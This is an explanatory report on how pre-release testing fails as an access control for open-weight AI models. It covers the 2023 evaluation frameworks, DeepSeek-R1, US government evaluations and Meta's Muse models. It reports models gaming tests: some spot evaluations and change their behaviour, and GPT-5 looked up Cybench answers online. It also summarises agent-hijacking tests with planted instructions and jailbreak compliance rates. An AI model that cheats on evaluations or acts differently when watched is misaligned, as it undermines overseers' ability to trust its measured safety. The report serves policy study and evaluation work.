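# Near-frontier open-weight AI models and the limits of testing as a control on access

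## How testing was meant to control access to dangerous AI

Near-frontier open-weight AI models are almost as capable as the best models of their time, and anyone can download them. The main plan for keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of the wrong hands, which took shape in 2023, is poorly suited to these models. Under that plan, a developer tests a new model for dangerous capabilities and decides from the results who may use it and how. This rule, called an evaluation gate, works only while someone can still restrict access to the model, which a developer can no longer do after publishing the weights.

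A model like the one behind ChatGPT is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and computers powerful enough to run them has the model.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, keep the weights of their strongest models private, so others can use these closed models only through an app or a programming interface. Other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, release open-weight models by uploading the weights to a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face from which anyone can download, run and modify them. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code needed to rebuild the model.

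Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a nerve agent. It changes the model's weights, so every copy includes it, but anyone with a copy can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new data. System-level safeguards run outside the model. They include classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious use, and account bans. These safeguards require a developer or host to control the user's access to the model, so they don't apply to someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine.

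### The plan of 2023

Set out as an argument, the plan goes like this:

1. Tests before release can detect whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as real help with building a biological weapon.
2. The developer controls who can use the model, and keeps that control after release.
3. If the tests find the capability, the developer can therefore hold the model back, offer it only to selected users, or add safeguards until the risk is acceptable.
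4. Few other developers are close enough to release an equivalent, so a capability that one developer holds back stays out of circulation.

Documents of the time state the claims about testing and control fairly openly, but they mostly leave the claim about other developers unstated, even though the plan is much less useful if that claim is false.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published in May 2023, was the fullest early statement of this approach. Its authors included academics and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so it was close to a shared view of the leading developers. It defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It called on developers to measure what a model could do if somebody misused it, which is the concern that matters most for open weights, and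 listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyberattack skills and help with acquiring weapons. It also called for tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully without being asked.

In this scheme, testing starts before the main training run, on smaller models that might give early warning. It continues at intervals during training and again before release, when outside researchers and auditors join in. The developer then releases the model gradually, giving more people access as evidence of safety accumulates. Testing and monitoring continue after release, and the developer "at any time, could adjust or terminate the deployment" in response to the results.

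An appendix to the paper lists nine things a developer can change if the test results look bad. They include the number of users, the tools the model can use (such as a web browser or code execution), the depth of users' access, and how closely the provider monitors the outputs. Nearly all nine are settings on a service the developer runs. Without that service, the developer's remaining choice is roughly which model to release: a smaller one, a narrower one, or one with some dangerous skill trained out of it.

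### From a research paper to company policy

Two companies wrote the idea into policy before the end of 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect in September, sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model reaches level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods). It also promised to pause training or delay release if a model reached a level whose safety measures were not ready.

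Anthropic required a level 3 model to pass red-teaming before release. World-class experts would spend dozens of hours on each subject trying to get the model, with its safeguards on, to help with catastrophic misuse, and they would have to fail. Anthropic also had to detect misuse automatically, store inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, and quickly fix newly found weaknesses. In limited cases, it might offer a dangerous capability only to a small group of vetted users.

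Anthropic applied the red-teaming rule to any release of weights, and added that passing might then be "difficult or impossible" because users could fine-tune the safeguards away. It estimated that anyone could "almost certainly" remove refusal training for less than 1% of what the model cost to train, so it assigned levels according to a model's underlying abilities, regardless of whether it refused requests. Taken literally, the policy all but rules out publishing the weights of a level 3 model, even though it has no separate rule about open weights.

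OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023. It would score each model, before and after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. For the scores before safeguards, OpenAI would test the worst case it knew of, including copies of the model fine-tuned for the misuse in question. It would deploy a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and it said that limiting access to trusted parties might be one way to bring a score down to that level.

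The two scores show where the plan depends on keeping the model closed. Suppose a model scores high on cybersecurity risk, and refusal training and monitoring together bring the score down to medium. OpenAI may then release the model as a service. If someone published the same weights, the monitoring would be gone and users could fine-tune away the refusals, so the high score would apply again.

A wider group of companies adopted the approach at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when they agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies joined at first, and more had joined by February 2025. The voluntary pledges covered severe risks, and Tech Monitor (2024) reported that they extended to products whose risks the companies could not mitigate. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the scientific report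 for the summit, welcomed the pledges and said regulation would have to accompany them.

There was already some reason to doubt that developers would keep voluntary promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), Politico found in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the agreed access to the UK's AI Safety Institute. The institute, a government testing body, has since become the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

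### What publishing the weights takes away

An open-weight developer can still test a model before publishing it and decide not to publish, but once the model is released, the developer loses the control that the plan assumes. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which is broadly sympathetic to openness, describes this loss of control. A developer can work with the sites that host the files to stop further downloads, but nobody can revoke the copies that people already have, and those people can pass them on. Licence terms that forbid certain uses are hard to enforce and easy for a malicious user to ignore. By default, the developer does not see how people use the model.

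For an open-weight model, a decision that Shevlane and colleagues imagined as gradual and reversible becomes a single yes or no, which the developer has to base on whatever the tests have found by then. That requires more from testing than they thought it could provide. They called testing necessary but not sufficient, partly because models can have abilities nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI's GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. After such a discovery, the developer of a closed model can test it again and tighten access, but if the weights are public, everyone who has a copy gets the improvement.

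The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model passes a test it should have failed, a developer that has kept the weights private has some chance to correct the mistake later.

Developers who keep their models closed also assume that nobody else will supply the same capability, and another developer's open release undermines that assumption. A company may test carefully, find something alarming and withhold its model, but if an open-weight model of similar ability is available, the person the company was worried about can download it instead. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous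 to release openly.

How much this matters depends on the capability lag, the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well on the same tests. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, of about 5 to 22 months depending on the task. With a lag of that size, restricting a closed model delays the spread of its capabilities but does not prevent it. The delay can be very useful if defenders use the time. An open-weight model that catches up on general tests may also still lag on a particular dangerous skill, so the estimate alone is not enough to determine how much a closed developer's caution still achieves.

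### Arguments for and against open weights

Kapoor and colleagues collect substantial reasons for publishing model weights. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending confidential data to anyone. A small company can adapt a model that it could never afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues put the computing cost of Meta's Llama 2 series at around $6 million in early 2024 prices. Scientists can look inside the model and repeat an experiment years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire old versions. Some research, such as simulating how people behave online, including their toxic remarks, needs a model without safety filters. Open weights also mean that a few companies no longer decide what a model may say. However, many questions about bias can't be answered without the training data, which developers often withhold.

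Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, granted that openness had until then done far more good than harm in software and AI. Publishing ordinary software tends to favour defenders, because many people can look for flaws and a fix is usually simple. But Seger and colleagues expected releasing highly capable AI to favour attackers, who can disable the safeguards and fine-tune for new harmful skills. Flaws in a model are also slow to study and hard to repair, and nobody can make users install the repaired version, which malicious users have every reason to avoid.

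Seger and colleagues also argued that good behaviour in tests on a closed model does not necessarily carry over once the weights are public, because other people will change the model in ways that no one could have tested beforehand. They wrote that risk assessments should therefore cover what a model could become after fine-tuning. They concluded that some future models would be too risky to open, "at least initially", and recommended staged release and controlled access for researchers as ways to keep many of the benefits of openness. They conceded that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the threshold for the most extreme risks.

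Kapoor and colleagues did not dispute that release is irreversible. They asked how much risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, which they call marginal risk. A language model that recites facts about a pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. They argued that to assess marginal risk properly, an analyst has to name the threat and the attacker, establish the existing risk and defences, show what open models add, consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions.

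Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 people a year attempt a certain kind of network break-in. With search engines and ordinary hacking tools, 5% succeed, or 10 attacks. A developer then publishes a model's weights, and 8% succeed using that model, or 16 attacks. If the developer had offered the same model only through an interface with safeguards, 6% would have succeeded. With an older open-weight model already in circulation, 7% would have succeeded.

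| The release compared with | Attacks without it | Attacks with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary tools | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| The same model behind a safeguarded interface | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| An older open-weight model | 14 | 16 | 2 |

Defenders get the new model too. If they use it to fix enough vulnerabilities that the success rate settles at 6%, there are 12 attacks a year. That is two more than if attackers had only search engines, and two fewer than if they had the older open model but not the new one.

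Comparing each new model only with the last one can hide how much the risk has grown overall. Suppose five developers publish one after another, each raising the success rate of attacks by one percentage point over the last model. Each can truthfully report that its release adds only two attacks a year, but together they raise the rate from 5% to 10% and double the number of attacks. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would measure risk against a world without other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". That baseline suits the question of whether a model is dangerous, but it is a poor guide to whether withholding the model would change anything when comparable open weights are already public.

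When Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven existing studies of misuse, they found the analysis incomplete in six, including work by Seger and colleagues on cyber risk. They added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show on its own that open models increase the danger. In their own analysis of two cases, they judged the marginal risk of open models low for software that automatically finds security holes, on the stated assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the risk considerable and defence hard. People had already used open image models to make vast numbers of these images, and many of the models ran on a phone or a laptop.

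The two groups disagreed less than the tone of the wider debate suggested. Seger and colleagues were writing mainly about models that did not exist yet, while Kapoor and colleagues were writing mainly about the evidence on existing ones. They differed over who should carry the burden of proof. If a mistake is irreversible, there is a case for demanding evidence of safety before a model is released. But a government that restricts models because of forecasts gives up real benefits to prevent harms that may never happen. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework has no method for weighing these benefits against these harms, and that it does not cover risks nobody has thought of.

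The US government chose to wait rather than restrict open weights. President Biden's executive order on AI had required a report on the subject from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department. In July 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring without mandatory restrictions, though it did not claim to have shown that open weights were safe. Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) explains that the agency used a marginal risk analysis. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), the agency called quantifying the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult" even with perfect predictions of what models would be able to do, and it admitted to offering "relatively little insight" into future models.

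NTIA advised the government to gather evidence and keep the option of imposing restrictions later. According to the summary in the Benton Institute's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency wanted the government to develop benchmarks that could trigger action, keep enough experts on staff to judge the results, and track how long capabilities took to reach open models after appearing in the leading closed ones.

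## DeepSeek-R1: open weights near the frontier, tested by others afterwards

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best on several well-known tests, and let anyone download it. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. This helps a great deal with mathematics, programming and science. OpenAI had introduced the method with its o1 models, which it previewed in September 2024 and released in full that December. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, modify and sell what they download.

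The paper that came with the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), explains how DeepSeek built it. The company took an existing model with 671 billion weights and trained it by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems whose answers a program could check, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. An experimental version, R1-Zero, received only this training. For R1 itself, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ran the reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples. It then ran a second round of reinforcement learning, partly to make the model more helpful and less harmful. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six much smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on the same samples, and published all eight models.

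The paper compares R1 with the December version of o1:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (a rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
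| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and came close in competitive programming, but it scored lower on factual knowledge and code editing. OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China, so DeepSeek compared its own measurements of R1 with the o1 scores that OpenAI had reported. Differences of about a point therefore mean very little.

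Judging by the 17 December date in its name, the o1 version in the table came out about a month before R1. The September preview came out about four months before R1. Both gaps are shorter than the 5 to 22 months that Epoch AI had estimated in 2024 for open models in general, although DeepSeek chose the tests in this comparison.

### What DeepSeek reported about safety

*DeepSeek-R1* reports R1's results on twenty benchmarks. None of them measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, how easily a user can talk it out of refusing, or how much it would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. DeepSeek may have run such tests privately, but the paper includes no results from them that outsiders could check.

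The paper did describe some safety training. In the last round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek scored R1's whole response for harmfulness, including the reasoning before the answer. The only number in the paper that reflects the effect of this training is a lower score on a set of factual questions in Chinese. R1 scored 63.7%, below DeepSeek's previous model, mainly because R1 declined to answer some of the questions. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could have scored above 70% without the safety training.

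R1-Zero never went through that last round. Its training rewarded only correct answers in the right format, and DeepSeek published its weights alongside R1's. Anyone who wanted strong reasoning without the harmlessness training could use R1-Zero instead of trying to remove that training from R1.

A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), appeared in *Nature* on 17 September 2025, almost eight months after the release. Guo, Yang and colleagues added a statement on ethics and safety, in which they acknowledged that users can jailbreak R1, or write prompts that get around its refusals, to obtain dangerous content such as plans for making explosives. They also wrote that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that anyone can fine-tune a public model in ways that weaken its protections.

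They also summarised safety tests covering public and in-house benchmarks, several languages and resistance to jailbreaks. From these they rated R1's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. With DeepSeek's "risk control system" added, they rated it as superior. Because this is a system-level safeguard, the higher rating applies only to services whose operators choose to run it. People who download the weights alone get a model rated moderate, and they can make it less safe.

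This was a real improvement on the January paper, but the tests in the statement mostly concern whether R1 produces harmful content when asked. Shevlane and colleagues had wanted developers to find out how much a model could add to an attacker's abilities. A model can do badly on tests for harmful content without giving an attacker any useful information.

### The US government's evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. NIST published the findings of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation on 30 September 2025 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 (a May update to R1) and DeepSeek's newer V3.1. It compared them with four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks,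 some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

CAISI's evaluation did not include o1, so it could not show whether R1 had matched o1 in January. It measured the gap between the two countries' models in the autumn. The best US model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's best, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best US model solved over 20% more tasks. The two sides did about equally well on science and general knowledge, according to iHLS, a security news site, and the US models were slightly ahead in mathematics.

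The cybersecurity tests came closest to measuring a dangerous capability. A model can score misleadingly well on such tests by finding the answers online. In a separate account of how models cheat on tests, NIST described three instances of GPT-5 doing this on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Such cheating can make a US lead look larger than it is, though three instances could have added at most 3 of the 40 tasks to GPT-5's score.

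CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material an agent reads. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks, such as handling somebody's email. NIST had described how CAISI builds such tests by extending AgentDojo, an existing test framework. In one test, the agent can type commands into a simulated computer, and the planted instructions are to download and run a program from an untrusted address. In others, the instructions are to copy out a database or send phishing emails.

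Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than those running on the US frontier models. This ratio does not show how often the attacks worked; the rates could be 12% and 1%, for example, or 60% and 5%. According to NIST, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details, all in a simulated environment.

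CAISI applied a common jailbreaking technique to plainly harmful requests. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models.

Hijacking harms whoever relies on the agent, so a company that reads the hijacking result can choose another model or limit what its agent may do. Someone who wants help with malware benefits from jailbreaking, so they will not be put off by learning that R1-0528 usually provides that help, and the 94% figure might even lead them to choose the model.

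Other outsiders were still finding problems in November 2025, when the security company CrowdStrike published a study of the code that DeepSeek's models write. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, summarised it in *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The models were more prone to write flawed code when the prompt mentioned subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, particularly repressed minority groups. The summary's title goes further than this evidence, because the higher rate of flaws could as easily be a side effect of training as intentional. An ordinary coding benchmark would miss this kind of fault, because nobody would think to put those subjects in the questions. People had been downloading DeepSeek's models for months by the time CrowdStrike reported it.

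### Objections to the evaluation

CAISI's evaluation was political from the start, in that President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models did.

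Eric Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* called CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece. Hartford makes uncensored models, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his complaints deserve an answer. He objected that CAISI looked for Chinese bias but not American bias, and that nobody outside could reproduce results from private benchmarks. He also thought CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, and with early US models. He believed this would have shown that open models in general have weaker safeguards and that DeepSeek was not unusual.

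The complaint about bias is fair against any evaluation that compares countries. Keeping benchmarks private stops outsiders from checking them, but it also stops developers from training on the questions. Hartford missed that CAISI's comparison included a US open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, even though he himself calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak". But one US open model is a small sample, and the 8% figure for jailbreaking covers the US models as a group, so it doesn't separate the effect of openness from that of nationality.

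Hartford's main charge was that CAISI blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app and running its weights. The app sends a user's prompts to servers in China, but a downloaded copy sends nothing, and Hartford invited readers to confirm this by watching their own network traffic. He is right that a warning about data going to China does not apply to a local copy. He also stressed that the evaluation contained no evidence of backdoors or spyware in the weights.

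However, the hijacking and jailbreaking results do not depend on where the data goes. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the models from their weights, without using the developers' services. If so, the DeepSeek results apply to exactly what Hartford recommends using, and they may make DeepSeek's app look less secure than it is, because the app can have the risk control system around it.

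That method also makes the comparison with the US models less even than it looks. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so CAISI must have reached them through a provider, possibly with safeguards running around the model. The gap between 94% and 8% could then reflect those safeguards as well as better refusal training. This is a problem for judging which company trains its models more carefully, but it matters much less for judging what an attacker can get, because an attacker can also run DeepSeek's weights without safeguards and can only reach the US models through a guarded service.

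Some of CAISI's later work bears on these complaints, though CAISI did not present it as a reply. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI said it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and had not picked them by their results. It also found the model cheaper to use than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, which doesn't fit the idea that CAISI only publishes bad news about Chinese AI. When CAISI assessed another Chinese open-weight model in 2026, NIST noted that users who run such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards do in tests. By that reasoning, if R1-0528 had refused every jailbreak in September 2025, the main difference would have been that a determined attacker needed to do some fine-tuning first.

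### What R1 changed

The 2023 plan depended on few developers being able to match what a careful company held back. DeepSeek, which had not joined the Seoul commitments, got close to a leading US model within months with R1 and released its weights openly. OpenAI could still decide who used o1, but it could no longer keep others from getting reasoning of roughly that quality elsewhere.

If CAISI had discovered something much worse in September 2025, such as R1 giving a novice real help in making a pathogen, governments could have warned laboratories and companies that sell DNA. But neither governments nor DeepSeek could have recalled the copies already on private machines. By then, according to NIST, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

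Official restrictions on DeepSeek had the same limit. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that NASA and the US Navy told their staff not to use it, and that anyone could download and modify it. An employer can protect its own data by banning a tool, but people who don't work there can still use it.

The same problem affects the rules that a developer writes for itself. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) marked which rules in an existing set assume that a developer can restrict access, monitor use or reverse a release. They concluded that open-weight developers should set their warning levels lower before release, since they will have fewer ways to respond afterwards. DeepSeek mentioned no warning levels in its January 2025 paper.

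Arguably, little harm came of this release. None of the tests described here showed that R1 could give an attacker dangerous help that was not already available. OpenAI had already released o1 to the public, under a framework that allowed release only if OpenAI judged the risk after safeguards to be medium or lower. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so the people best placed to misuse them already have resources.

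Both arguments are weaker than they appear. OpenAI judged o1 with safeguards around it, so its judgement is weak evidence about a similar model without them. The argument about computing power applies less to the six small models that DeepSeek also published. The one with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1's size, scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics test, against 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. So it is probably fair to say that R1 was not dangerous enough for its release to matter much, and that DeepSeek published no evidence that would have let anyone know this beforehand.

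Newer models now score well above R1. DeepSeek measured R1 at 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. When CAISI ran the same test in April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 96%. On SWE-bench Verified, R1 got 49.2%, V4 Pro 74% and GPT-5.5 81%, although DeepSeek and CAISI set up the test differently, which affects the numbers. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put an open-weight model released in June 2026 level with GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. R1 can still be downloaded, but an attacker choosing an open-weight model today would have little reason to pick it.

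## Llama, Qwen and Kimi K2.5: what developers test before publishing weights

DeepSeek published R1 without reporting any test of whether the model could help an attacker. A review from RAND, a US research institute, suggests that few developers tested their models in ways suited to open weights. The review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, examines how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices, mostly designed for closed models, don't account for risks that come with published weights. They propose four approaches, labeled PE1 to PE4, which they call proportional evaluation. Only one of the 37 families met all four, and most met none.

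A model family that met none of the four criteria may still have gone through plenty of ordinary testing. Meta, for example, has written detailed rules for when it will release a model and has applied them to both closed and open models.

### Meta's rules for releasing weights

Meta joined the Seoul commitments in May 2024. In February 2025 it adopted its *Frontier AI Framework*, which makes a model's release depend on evaluations. Meta said it intended to keep releasing its models openly.

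Meta identifies catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and describes threat scenarios that would be essential steps towards each outcome. In one scenario, a model carries out an entire break-in at a company with fully patched systems and excellent security, for much less than the service would cost on the black market. Meta then lists the abilities a model would need, such as solving complex hacking challenges as well as a professional can. If testers find all of those abilities, they assess whether the model could make the scenario possible.

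Meta later revised these rules and renamed them. It was using the second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, by April 2026.

| Risk level | February 2025 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | The model could uniquely enable a scenario once deployed, or substantially contribute to one during development: continue only with sufficient safeguards |
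| High | The model gives significant help towards a scenario: do not release, and reduce the risk to moderate | The model could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant help: release | The model could not substantially contribute: deploy |

For a high-risk model, the rule changed from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations". This makes a fairly small practical difference, because under the 2025 rules, staff also had to bring the risk down to moderate, and Meta could then release the model. The change at the critical level is larger, because Meta no longer commits to stopping development outright. However, version 2 also adds loss of control over AI systems as a third area of risk.

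Version 2 also changes what Meta compares a model with. In 2025, Meta counted an outcome only if nobody could already cause it with existing tools and resources. Read literally, that includes other companies' AI models, so every capable open model would shorten the list of outcomes Meta had to consider. Meta now compares the model with existing tools, excluding general-purpose AI. On paper, at least, this stops Meta from dismissing a danger because a competitor's model already poses it.

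Both versions leave a lot to judgement. In a footnote to the 2025 rules, Meta conceded that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to measure definitively how much a model helps an attacker. Experts discuss the evidence, and senior staff make the final assessment. Two careful groups could look at the same test results and disagree about whether to publish the weights.

The bigger difficulty for open weights is at the high risk level, because Meta can't use monitoring or account bans to lower the risk once the weights are published. Version 2 requires a risk level of "moderate or lower" whether Meta publishes a model's weights or offers the model as a service. If Meta applies this strictly, a high-risk model should be much harder to publish than to offer as a service.

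The 2025 rules applied only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available. A developer that stayed a few months behind could publish one model after another without the rules covering any of them, even if each was more capable than the models that had worried people a year before.

### Llama 4

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in April 2025, two months after adopting the framework. By its own rules, Meta must have judged the risk moderate or Llama 4 outside the framework's scope. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has assessed leading developers. One part of that assessment, *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), listed Maverick in July as a frontier model with fully released weights and no tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning protections built to survive further training.

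Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted to raising some of Llama 4's benchmark scores by testing specialised versions that it had not released. The released version scored lower. These benchmarks measured ordinary ability, so the harm was mostly to Meta's reputation. The same substitution in a safety test would be much more serious. If a developer tested a version with stronger refusal training than the one it published, people who relied on the results would expect the model they downloaded to refuse more harmful requests than it does.

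### Why Meta kept Muse Spark closed

Meta released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model on 8 April 2026. According to Fortune, people could use it in the Meta AI assistant but do little with it outside Meta's products.

Before Muse Spark launched, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in a manifesto on superintelligence that Meta had to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of "novel safety concerns" (quoted in Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*). Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that he still said on launch day that the Muse family would include new open-source models.

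The test results are consistent with a safety motive, though they don't prove one. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. It found the model substantially better than human experts in biological knowledge and in troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to one of its threat scenarios. It rated the risk moderate or lower after adding refusals on dangerous topics, ways to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time.

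Meta assumed closed access in that assessment, meaning users would not have the weights, so it excluded malicious fine-tuning, the test that matters most for an open release. It also put off a full assessment of whether the model could help develop new kinds of biological weapon until a future deployment called for one. The safety report is otherwise long and fairly candid.

Muse Spark refused 98.0% of the requests in one biological test and 99.4% in a test about chemical agents, higher rates than every model Meta compared it with. These are among the best results Meta reported for the model, but they would not carry over to published weights, because Meta measured them on the deployed system with its safeguards running.

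Meta also tested a "helpful-only" version of Muse Spark that had not gone through alignment training, the stage at which a model learns to refuse. This version is reasonably close to what an attacker would have after removing the refusals from published weights. But an attacker could also train the model on material about weapons, so testing a helpful-only model is not a worst-case test.

The test results also call for caution because Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of awareness of being evaluated that Apollo had observed. In Meta's own tests, the model's output referred to a possible test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from internal ones. Meta found signs that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities.

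### How much Meta could protect by withholding Muse Spark

Meta compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models, which it did not name, on tasks related to making and using chemical and biological weapons. These are among the most revealing numbers in the report:

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
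| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an attack | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

One open model scored slightly higher than Muse Spark on the biological tasks and matched it on carrying out an attack. Small differences may be noise, and the zeros could mean that a model refused to answer rather than that it didn't know. Even so, anyone could already download a model that was about as capable on most of these tasks as one Meta rated high risk before safeguards.

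General benchmarks gave a similar impression. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, wrote that on most of them Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, two open-weight models released around the same time.

This makes the marginal risk of publishing Muse Spark look small, at least for biology. The risk is less clear for chemistry, where Muse Spark led the best open model by 13 points. There is still a case for keeping the model closed, because a second model with the same dangerous ability can be easier to run or less likely to refuse, and small marginal risks add up over successive releases. Meta's new baseline accounts for this build-up.

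### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a laptop. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it came with a 6,500-word essay in which Zuckerberg criticised US "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, he also asked the US government to reduce regulatory obstacles to open models and said that Meta's board was adopting a structure that would let the board define the safety criteria for the company's models.

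These reasons, which may be good ones, are about competition and regulation. They would apply equally to a dangerous model, so the safety case for Glimmer has to come from its tests. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* reports that Meta rated Glimmer's risk as moderate or lower in all three areas. Verdict, a business technology site, adds that Meta assessed the model specifically for open-weight release.

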